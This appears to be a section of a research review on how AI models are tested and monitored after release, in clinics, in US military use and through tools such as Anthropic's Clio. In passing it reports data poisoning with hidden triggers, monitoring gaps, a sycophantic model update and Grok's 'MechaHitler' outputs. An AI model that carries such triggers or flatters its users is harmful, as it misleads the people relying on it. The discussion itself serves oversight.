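One AI model produced these numbers by rating text, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check its ratings against human experts. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites research in which different AI judges barely agreed on absolute scores (0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though each was consistent with itself. Another judge might have found a fall of one point or three. Some fall was also to be expected, because the profiles of vulnerable users described people whom bad advice would hurt more. The finding that typical disclosure does not close the gap is more informative. However, nobody acted on the advice, so the study cannot show how often it would have harmed someone.

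### NOHARM: potentially severe errors

Doctors ask models for advice too. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford. The cases cover ten specialties, and each case has ten variants with changed details that should not affect the recommendation. The latest version of the study includes models tested in May and June 2026.

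The researchers listed possible actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 actions across all cases. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9. A system makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or less. An error counts as potentially severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

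Twenty general models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have counted as potentially severe in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no action. Every model did worse on the variants, although the right answer had not changed.

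The clinical tools did best, but EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a comparison at NYU Langone in which general models beat two clinical products. That comparison used HealthBench, a test OpenAI created, and which kind of tool ranks higher may depend on the test.

NOHARM's error rates are far from rates of injury. Let *e* be the rate of potentially severe errors, *a* the chance that the doctor does not correct one, and *h* the chance that an uncorrected error seriously harms the patient. The rate of serious harm is then

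$$e \times a \times h$$

The benchmark measures only *e*. If doctors failed to correct 30% of the errors and one in ten of those caused serious harm (both invented figures), the worst system's error rate of 24.6% would lead to a serious harm rate of about 0.7%, and the best system's 2.9% would lead to less than 0.1%. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told but a patient asking the same question might not. NOHARM did not test patients.

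Wu and colleagues tested 101 physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases under different conditions. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but worse than many AI systems did alone. Physicians who used the model exchanged only 1.8 messages with it on average and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Plans that included all of those recommendations would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the model's advice. Users in the Oxford trial also failed to carry over information from the model, so medical training evidently doesn't prevent this.

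### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tested a tool called AI Consult on patients in its own clinics, with a control group. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda built the tool on GPT-4o, one of the models that had failed to help the Oxford participants.

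AI Consult runs automatically. Whenever clinicians finish a section of the patient's electronic record, the software sends what they have written to the model through the API. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a warning. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning but still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half its clinicians access to AI Consult. For the others, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording its warnings without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

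The error rates below are for the main study period in March and April, and are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) |
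| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) |

OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of its authors and selected the physicians who rated the records. Random assignment and blind rating protect against much of the bias this could cause. But the physicians saw only the written record, and AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

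The tool took a lot of work to run. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button for advice, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. In the first weeks of the new version, many simultaneous requests slowed the responses, so Penda rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. It also adjusted the thresholds for warnings, because clinicians ignore a tool that gives too many.

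Even then, clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many red warnings unresolved as those who could not see them. Penda appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and showed each clinician how often they left a warning unresolved. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning then fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI Consult group, while it stayed at about 40% in the control group. During the first month, treatment errors had been only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model was the same throughout, so most of the later gain probably came from the technical fixes and the coaching. The median visit was longer with AI Consult, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

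Two patients died after AI Consult generated warnings that their clinicians may not have seen. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Warnings were not reliably visible at the time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the control group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool recorded warnings in shadow mode, which hid them from the clinician. Korom and colleagues judged that both deaths might have been preventable, and found no safety report in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

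### Whether Penda's patients did better

Eight days after a visit, Penda phones patients to ask how they feel. Of those treated with AI Consult, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not give an answer. Patients' own reports can also mislead. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% versus 12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicine they wanted.

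*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later, larger test of outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in treatment failure but cannot establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need at least about 10,800 patients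 in each group, more than twice as many as this one had. The researchers estimate that detecting a difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take over 100,000 patients.

The records improved again. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, and the experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6%. Penda had added no incentives to use the tool during this trial, so better uptake might have produced a larger effect. The model cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics, though the four cents excludes the cost of building and supporting the software.

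Individual patients can still benefit in ways that an average does not show. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credited AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart murmur that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect and started treatment.

### What developers of health chatbots test and publish

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, November 2026) describes Google's tests of the underlying model and then of each product, followed by monitoring after release. At every stage, Google uses questions with fixed answers, automated grading by other models, and expert review. It assesses accuracy, safety and usefulness separately, because a correct answer can still be dangerous or too complicated to act on. Before releasing a product, it may run a pilot or a silent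 trial like Penda's shadow mode.

Google's researchers acknowledge in their paper that real questions often differ greatly from test questions, and they consider user complaints insufficient for monitoring. Ideally, they write, monitoring would extend to what happens to users' health, but the necessary data are spread across organisations. For example, Google may hold the conversation in which someone described chest pain, while a hospital holds the record of the heart attack.

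OpenAI publishes results on HealthBench, where o3, its strongest health model in mid-2025, scored twice as high as GPT-4o. Its account of the Penda study describes a "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them (OpenAI). That study, done in Nairobi, is the most thorough published test of an OpenAI model in real medical use, but it tested a tool used by trained clinicians, with a supervisor watching the results.

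Neither company appears to publish how often real conversations with its consumer chatbots contain unsafe medical advice, or what users did after receiving it. Outside physicians have found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe, according to research cited in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses*. A developer could follow Penda's example and ask consenting users a week later whether they had seen a doctor and what the doctor found. Judging by Penda's calls, many would not answer and some who had received poor care would be content with it, so the developer would also need permission to check a sample of medical records.

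## Commercial models in military and classified use

When soldiers and intelligence analysts use a commercial model on a classified network, only people with the right security clearance can see what it wrote. By contrast, Google and OpenAI can examine the health questions that people put to their consumer chatbots. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has given commercial models to more than a million of its staff since December 2025, but has published very little about how it tested them.

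### How the models reached the armed forces

In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic also loosened its terms for national security customers. It kept contractual bans on using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

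In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon now runs tools based on those prototypes on its classified networks.

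General staff got access through GenAI.mil, a web portal that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three are cleared to handle sensitive but unclassified data (Impact Level 5). This clearance concerns data security and does not assure that a model's answers are right.

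In May 2026 the Pentagon also announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold classified data. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that one of the eight, Reflection, had not yet publicly released a model. Outsiders therefore had no version of its technology to test.

About 80,000 Pentagon staff used generative AI at the start of 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil and about half a million used it almost every day, according to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cites another official for the figure in its title. The number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the portal, so the two officials were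 presumably counting different things or using figures from different dates. Warren complained that the Pentagon had offered only such numbers as evidence of success.

The military versions can differ from the models the public uses. Anthropic said in 2025 that its Claude Gov models refuse less often when they handle classified material. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was an early draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then hours later told it to disregard the confirmation.

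An analyst may need a model that refuses less, since the job can involve asking how a bomb works. But the refusal rates in a developer's system card apply to the public model, so a version trained to refuse less needs its own tests.

### Confirmed uses and anonymous reports

The most sensitive use that a named official has confirmed is in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence data and supports targeting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September 2026 that all Maven work had moved from Claude to other models "months ago". About 90% of all classified work had moved by then, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". He did not describe what Claude had done in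 Maven.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents (models that pursue a goal over many steps using software tools) continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, quote the Pentagon's promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". For more routine work, officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

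| Use | Who has described it | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, logistics and office documents | The Pentagon | How often the output is wrong |
| Reports to Congress | Pentagon officials, according to Hale | Who checks the text |
| Claude, then other models, in Maven | Michael, by name | Which tasks the models perform |
| Agent Network for battle management | The Pentagon | Whether commanders already rely on it |
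| AI in the war in Iran | Warren, without naming a model | Which models, and whether they influenced a strike |

Anonymous accounts mostly describe daily work. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring a document to the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, although the Pentagon had announced in the spring that staff had built 100,000. The official and the Pentagon may mean different things by "agent". Neither account shows how typical the official's experience is.

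### What the published tests cover

No developer appears to have published a test of its model on intelligence analysis, military planning or targeting. The National Security Agency (NSA) plays a key role in the US government's voluntary programme for testing models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

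Academics have built public benchmarks of military decision-making, such as *WARBENCH* (2026) and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which examines legal risk and moral harm. These benchmarks can compare models on invented scenarios, but outsiders don't know which instructions, data and tools the Pentagon gives a model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* had to rely on procurement databases and news reports just to identify which programmes use language models. Where a contract named no model, the paper sometimes inferred one from the functions described.

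Defence procurement normally requires much more. Engineers must first define what a system is for and where it will operate, then list the ways it could cause harm. A US military standard, MIL-STD-882, requires them to eliminate those hazards where possible and reduce the rest, and sets thresholds for acceptable risk. Verification then checks that the system meets its safety specification, and validation checks that it does its job in its real environment without unacceptable risk. A safety case is the argument, based on this evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use.

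In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and her colleague Sarah Myers West argue that developers' evaluations do not fit this process. They start from the premise that nothing can be safe in general. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use, and have no test for vehicles of every kind. Likewise, a model's score on general puzzles is weak evidence of its fitness for command and control. Red-teaming has the same weakness if the testers look for harmful answers without knowing what would count as harm in the system's actual use.

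They also object that no public body has decided how much risk from military AI is acceptable. For other safety-critical systems, engineers can express such a decision as a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often a system may fail when it is needed. The last column of the table below applies the rule of three to each level's upper limit.

| Level | Permitted chance of failure on demand | Independent tests without a failure needed to show the upper limit, with 95% confidence |
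|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

In the NOHARM medical benchmark, the best system made potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases, a rate that would put it in the lowest level. This comparison is only a rough guide, because medical questions differ from military ones and engineers usually assign these levels to protective functions such as an emergency shutdown. Passing 30,000 tests is evidence only about the configuration tested. The Pentagon replaced the model behind Maven within months, so any evidence that Claude was reliable there would not automatically apply to its successors.

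Khlaaf argues that small errors in routine documents can spread into intelligence and decisions, so such evidence matters even for tasks where few people would demand it, such as filling in a travel form. Suppose five offices in turn use a model to summarise the previous office's summary, and each step has a 2% chance of adding a serious error that nobody catches. The last summary then has a roughly 10% chance ($1-0.98^5$) of containing at least one. It is not known how often military documents pass through such a chain.

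Khlaaf is also concerned about security. Commercial models learn from internet text, where an adversary could plant material that makes a model misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger. Tests that don't include the trigger will not find the fault. If the military trains a model further on secret data, outsiders with access to its answers may also be able to extract some of that data. For these reasons, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker conclude in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that military AI may need to be separated from commercial models altogether.

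Separation would remove some of these risks, but purpose-built systems can also be dangerous. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves cite the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender as error-prone tools that contributed to civilian deaths in Gaza, and neither is a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT). Their argument about testing is stronger because it applies to both kinds of system.

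### What the Pentagon and the developers reply

After the 2025 contracts, a reporter asked the Pentagon whether it had tested the four companies' models for military use. An official answered that the Pentagon would assess risks "as part of" the prototyping work and was "exercising risk management practices", according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The official declined to say more. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, found it odd that the official did not mention testing and evaluation.

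A generous reading of the answer is that the Pentagon would test each use as it developed the prototype. That would meet Khlaaf's demand for tests of specific applications, although she wanted an independent assessment before experiments began. The prototypes have since led to working tools, but the Pentagon has not published the results of any such tests. It may have run them and classified the results. Khlaaf points out, however, that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing.

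Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it conducts "rigorous safety testing", citing an international certificate and good rankings for resisting manipulation and avoiding hallucination. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, and the rankings come from general tests, so neither deals with a military task. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not reply.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes its agreement to supply AI to classified networks. The contract language it includes requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic environments before AI is used in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. That clause does not clearly cover a model that summarises intelligence for an officer who then chooses a target. OpenAI also said it had earlier declined classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

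The Pentagon's main argument for moving fast is that adversaries will not wait. Delay is harmful if it leaves troops with worse tools, but commanders can weigh that harm against the danger of errors only if somebody has measured the errors. When Michael compared the models in Maven, he said that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. OpenAI had similar evidence of user satisfaction before it released its sycophantic update in April 2025.

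Richard and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that AI agents weaken eight assumptions behind them. One is that the tested system stays the same, but an agent that stores memories may behave differently a week later with no announced change. Another is that testing the parts gives evidence about the whole, but agents working together can produce errors that none makes alone. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers cannot currently support a broad claim that such a system is safe.

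Testers may still be able to support narrower claims, for example by defining a limited mission, measuring how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs, and setting a date after which the evidence expires. Richard and colleagues did not test any system in use, and some of the methods they propose still need validation. But their approach would let the Pentagon approve a specific use without first testing everything a model can do.

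### The government's evaluation of Grok

In July 2025, the month xAI won its Pentagon contract, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf attributes this to a change xAI made to the system prompt. Grok was then missing from a platform where the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, lets officials try out models. The GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence was not a final decision. FedScoop also reported that two anonymous sources had told Wired they believed an earlier purchase had fallen through because of Grok's statements.

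The chief AI officer of the General Services Administration (GSA) told FedScoop that the agency had set up a safety team to test each family of models for performance, hate speech and resistance to attack. The team reviewed Grok 3 and Grok 4 and found Grok 4 suitable within the agency's guidelines, according to Particle.news' *GSA Clears xAI’s Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal*. In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced an agreement that lets federal agencies buy Grok 4 for 42 cents each until March 2027. The agreement also offered a route to versions that meet the Pentagon's security levels.

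Despite the favourable finding, government insiders were worried in early 2026 that Grok was erratic and sycophantic, according to Wilkins in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok*. An essay in Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog, argued that the government's own AI rules required it to suspend Grok pending a full safety review. Instead, xAI reached a deal in February for classified systems, and Grok became available on GenAI.mil six months later.

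The GSA reviewed Grok for federal agencies in general, and there is no sign that the review covered military tasks. It also concerned particular versions of Grok with particular instructions. The July episode followed a change to the instructions alone. xAI could presumably make another such change in minutes, so a single approval gives limited assurance about a model a year later.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

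In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, holding that suppliers must not restrict the lawful use of defence software. Anthropic rejected the new terms on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

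Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the Pentagon's actions were "illegal and baseless". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

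Excluding Anthropic still leaves the Pentagon open to influence from its other suppliers, because each developer trains its own models and decides how the next version will behave. Khlaaf, who has criticised the Pentagon for testing too little, warned after the "MechaHitler" episode that companies have "far too much control over our military systems". OpenAI's agreement relies on this kind of influence, since the company keeps full control of its safety software and can update it.

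Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. It appears not to have decided by early December either, so the September ruling still stands.

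### Who can see an error on a classified network

The user is the first person who could notice a mistake, but may not have time to compare a summary with hundreds of intercepted messages. A supervisor or a military tester may also notice it if the network keeps the prompt and the answer. In October 2026, the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on matters including the rules for keeping such records (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Without the records, investigators could not later establish whether an error came from the model, the underlying intelligence or the user.

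Fewer people can examine how a model is used at higher levels of secrecy. The Pentagon plans to put advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which are closed even to most people with a top-secret clearance. An engineer who could recognise a fault in the model may therefore never see that fault occur.

Developers sometimes keep some access to military deployments of their models, though most have less than they do with their own apps. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud, with its own classifiers and some cleared staff, and does not install them on disconnected devices. It describes the classifiers as a way to verify that nobody crosses its "red lines", such as mass surveillance or directing autonomous weapons. A classifier built for that purpose might not flag an intelligence summary that confuses two villages, because summarising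 intelligence is a permitted use. The four 2025 contracts also provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information, but the public cannot see whether this includes error reports.

Even the terms of use are hard to check from outside. OpenAI amended its agreement in March to cover personal data bought from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the restriction on intelligence agencies was in the contract. Carson is not a neutral observer, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but readers cannot tell whether he is right without the full contract.

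Warren asked the Pentagon in July how it checks the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information and how it compares companies' models for a given task. Some of the answers would have to stay secret, since an enemy could exploit a model's known weaknesses. Shanahan, who faced the same constraint when he ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said he had still felt he owed the public an account of how testing was done. The Pentagon could give such an account by publishing which kinds of task it tests, who carries out the tests and what error rate would stop a deployment, while keeping the results classified.

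## What developers can see of their models' use, and what they publish

A developer may learn almost nothing about what its model writes on a classified network. It usually learns more about civilian use, though the amount depends on how the model reaches the user.

| Route | What the developer can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Its own app | Whole conversations, account history, ratings | What the user did afterwards |
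| API | The text sent and returned, the paying account | Who the end user is, and what happens to the answer |
| API under a contract that forbids storage | The text while the model is answering, the volume of traffic | Any earlier conversation |
| Cloud reseller | Whatever the reseller passes on | Often the text, and sometimes the deployer's identity |
| Downloaded weights | The number of downloads, public reports | Nearly everything else |

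API traffic leaves out much of what a developer would need to recognise a mistake, such as a police officer's corrections to a Draft One report. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) adds that deployers and their users often expect privacy from the company that runs the model. That company may still process the data anonymously for safety or commercial reasons.

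Some business customers have "zero retention" terms, under which the developer does not keep their traffic. The model still has to process each request, so an automatic filter can in principle block a dangerous one. But if a complaint arrives a month later, the developer has no conversation to look up. It will also struggle to notice a pattern that builds up over several sessions.

When a developer sells access to a model through a cloud reseller, the reseller runs the model. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral Large, which Microsoft hosts on Azure, so Microsoft receives the requests. The developer may therefore not know who is deploying its model, which may be why OpenAI found no traffic from the maker of the Alilo bunny.

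People who download a model's weights often run it on rented cloud servers, where the cloud company handles the traffic. If they use their own hardware, no outside organisation handles it. Whisper's download count does not show how many copies went to hospitals.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in millions of conversations without staff reading them. It works in five steps (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

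1. A model reads each conversation and notes attributes such as the task the user wanted done. Ordinary software adds others, such as the number of turns.
2. Clio converts each description of a task into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar vectors. It then sorts the vectors into clusters.
3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
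4. Clio arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings such as writing assistance.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by language or by how often the model refused.

The sorting method is called *k*-means. If $x_i$ is the vector for conversation *i*, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of the cluster that contains it, the method looks for clusters that make

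$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until little changes. Nobody has to name the categories in advance, so Clio can turn up uses that Anthropic had not thought of.

Clio protects privacy in several ways. The models that write the descriptions and summaries have instructions to omit private details. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and another model then removes any remaining summaries that reveal something private.

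Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it had chosen. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so developers can afford to use such a tool.

The privacy results are harder to judge. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no cluster summary contained private information. But if every cluster held at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 summaries to check. Finding no leaks in a sample that small would be compatible with a true leak rate of about 3%. Clio also lacks a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from Clio's output.

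Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed. Clio also showed where Anthropic's safety classifiers were flagging too much or too little.

Rare problems are harder to detect because a cluster must reach a minimum size, for which *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example. If a dangerous pattern occurs in 0.01% of conversations, Anthropic would need a sample of 500,000 to expect 50 cases. That would cost only about $244, but the cases would also have to be grouped in the same cluster. Allan Brooks's delusion about a formula, for example, might well have been grouped with requests for help with mathematics.

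The published results come from a million conversations on the free and Pro versions of claude.ai, and exclude business customers, including everyone who uses the API. They therefore cover the use that Anthropic could already see best. They would not include products such as medical scribes, police software and talking toys.

Even a perfect summary of every conversation would describe only what the user and the model wrote. A question about the maximum dose of a medicine may come from a nurse, a novelist or someone planning an overdose. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish a user's intentions or directly observe the full effects of AI on society. Penda phoned its patients to learn how they were doing, which no analysis of the traffic between its clinics and OpenAI could have shown.

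### What practitioners told NIST

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked people who build, deploy and test AI systems what stops them from monitoring these systems after release. NIST published the answers in March 2026 as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops, which had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 members of a larger consortium.

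They sorted monitoring into six kinds. The examples in the table come from the cases described earlier.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether a scribe makes more errors after an update |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Whether Penda's warnings arrive in time |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for the people using it? | Whether a chatbot flatters its users |
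| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Whether planted text makes a model misbehave |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether a toy maker breaks the usage policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether talking toys affect children's development |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject, which would be consistent with OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update.

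Many of the obstacles arise because one organisation has information that another needs. A developer often does not know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. Deployers, in turn, complained that they cannot see how an outside supplier handles their data or whether its application is trustworthy. A deployer that is willing to share its logs may still be unable to, because they contain personal data or because it has promised its customers confidentiality.

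Software companies have established channels for reporting security flaws, but one participant said it was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour. Others said that organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Employees who use AI through personal accounts add to the confusion, because their employer may not know they use it.

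One participant expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Other obstacles to monitoring include its cost, a shortage of qualified staff, and suppliers that release new features faster than customers can check them. There are also few agreed standards for what to measure, so two hospitals could monitor the same AI scribe and produce figures that can't be compared.

NIST AI 800-4 catalogues experts' views and does not measure how often each obstacle prevents monitoring. The participants had a stake in the subject, and some may have had a product to defend. But developers, deployers and independent testers all took part, and their complaints about missing information are consistent, which makes it less likely that one group was just blaming another.

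### What the Transparency Index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first index in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. These scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, and no 2026 edition appears to be out yet.

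The 17-point fall overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the others became stricter. The group of companies also changed, and the 2025 average would have been about 46 without Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which were scored for the first time. Only seven companies prepared reports for the index, half as many as in 2024, and companies that prepare them tend to score higher.

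Some of the decline was real, however, because some companies no longer disclosed facts they had disclosed in earlier years. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. All six were scored on the same new indicators, so the stricter test alone is unlikely to explain such different results.

Companies were particularly secretive about what happens after release.

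| Company | Usage data (5 indicators) | Impact (7 indicators) | Post-deployment monitoring (7 indicators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

The "impact" indicators mostly cover who uses the model and in which products, for example which government contracts are the largest, but not how many people it harmed. The "monitoring" indicators include whether the company discloses incidents of misuse, summarises user feedback, or promises not to sue researchers who test its model in good faith. A company could score full marks in all three columns without measuring any outcomes.

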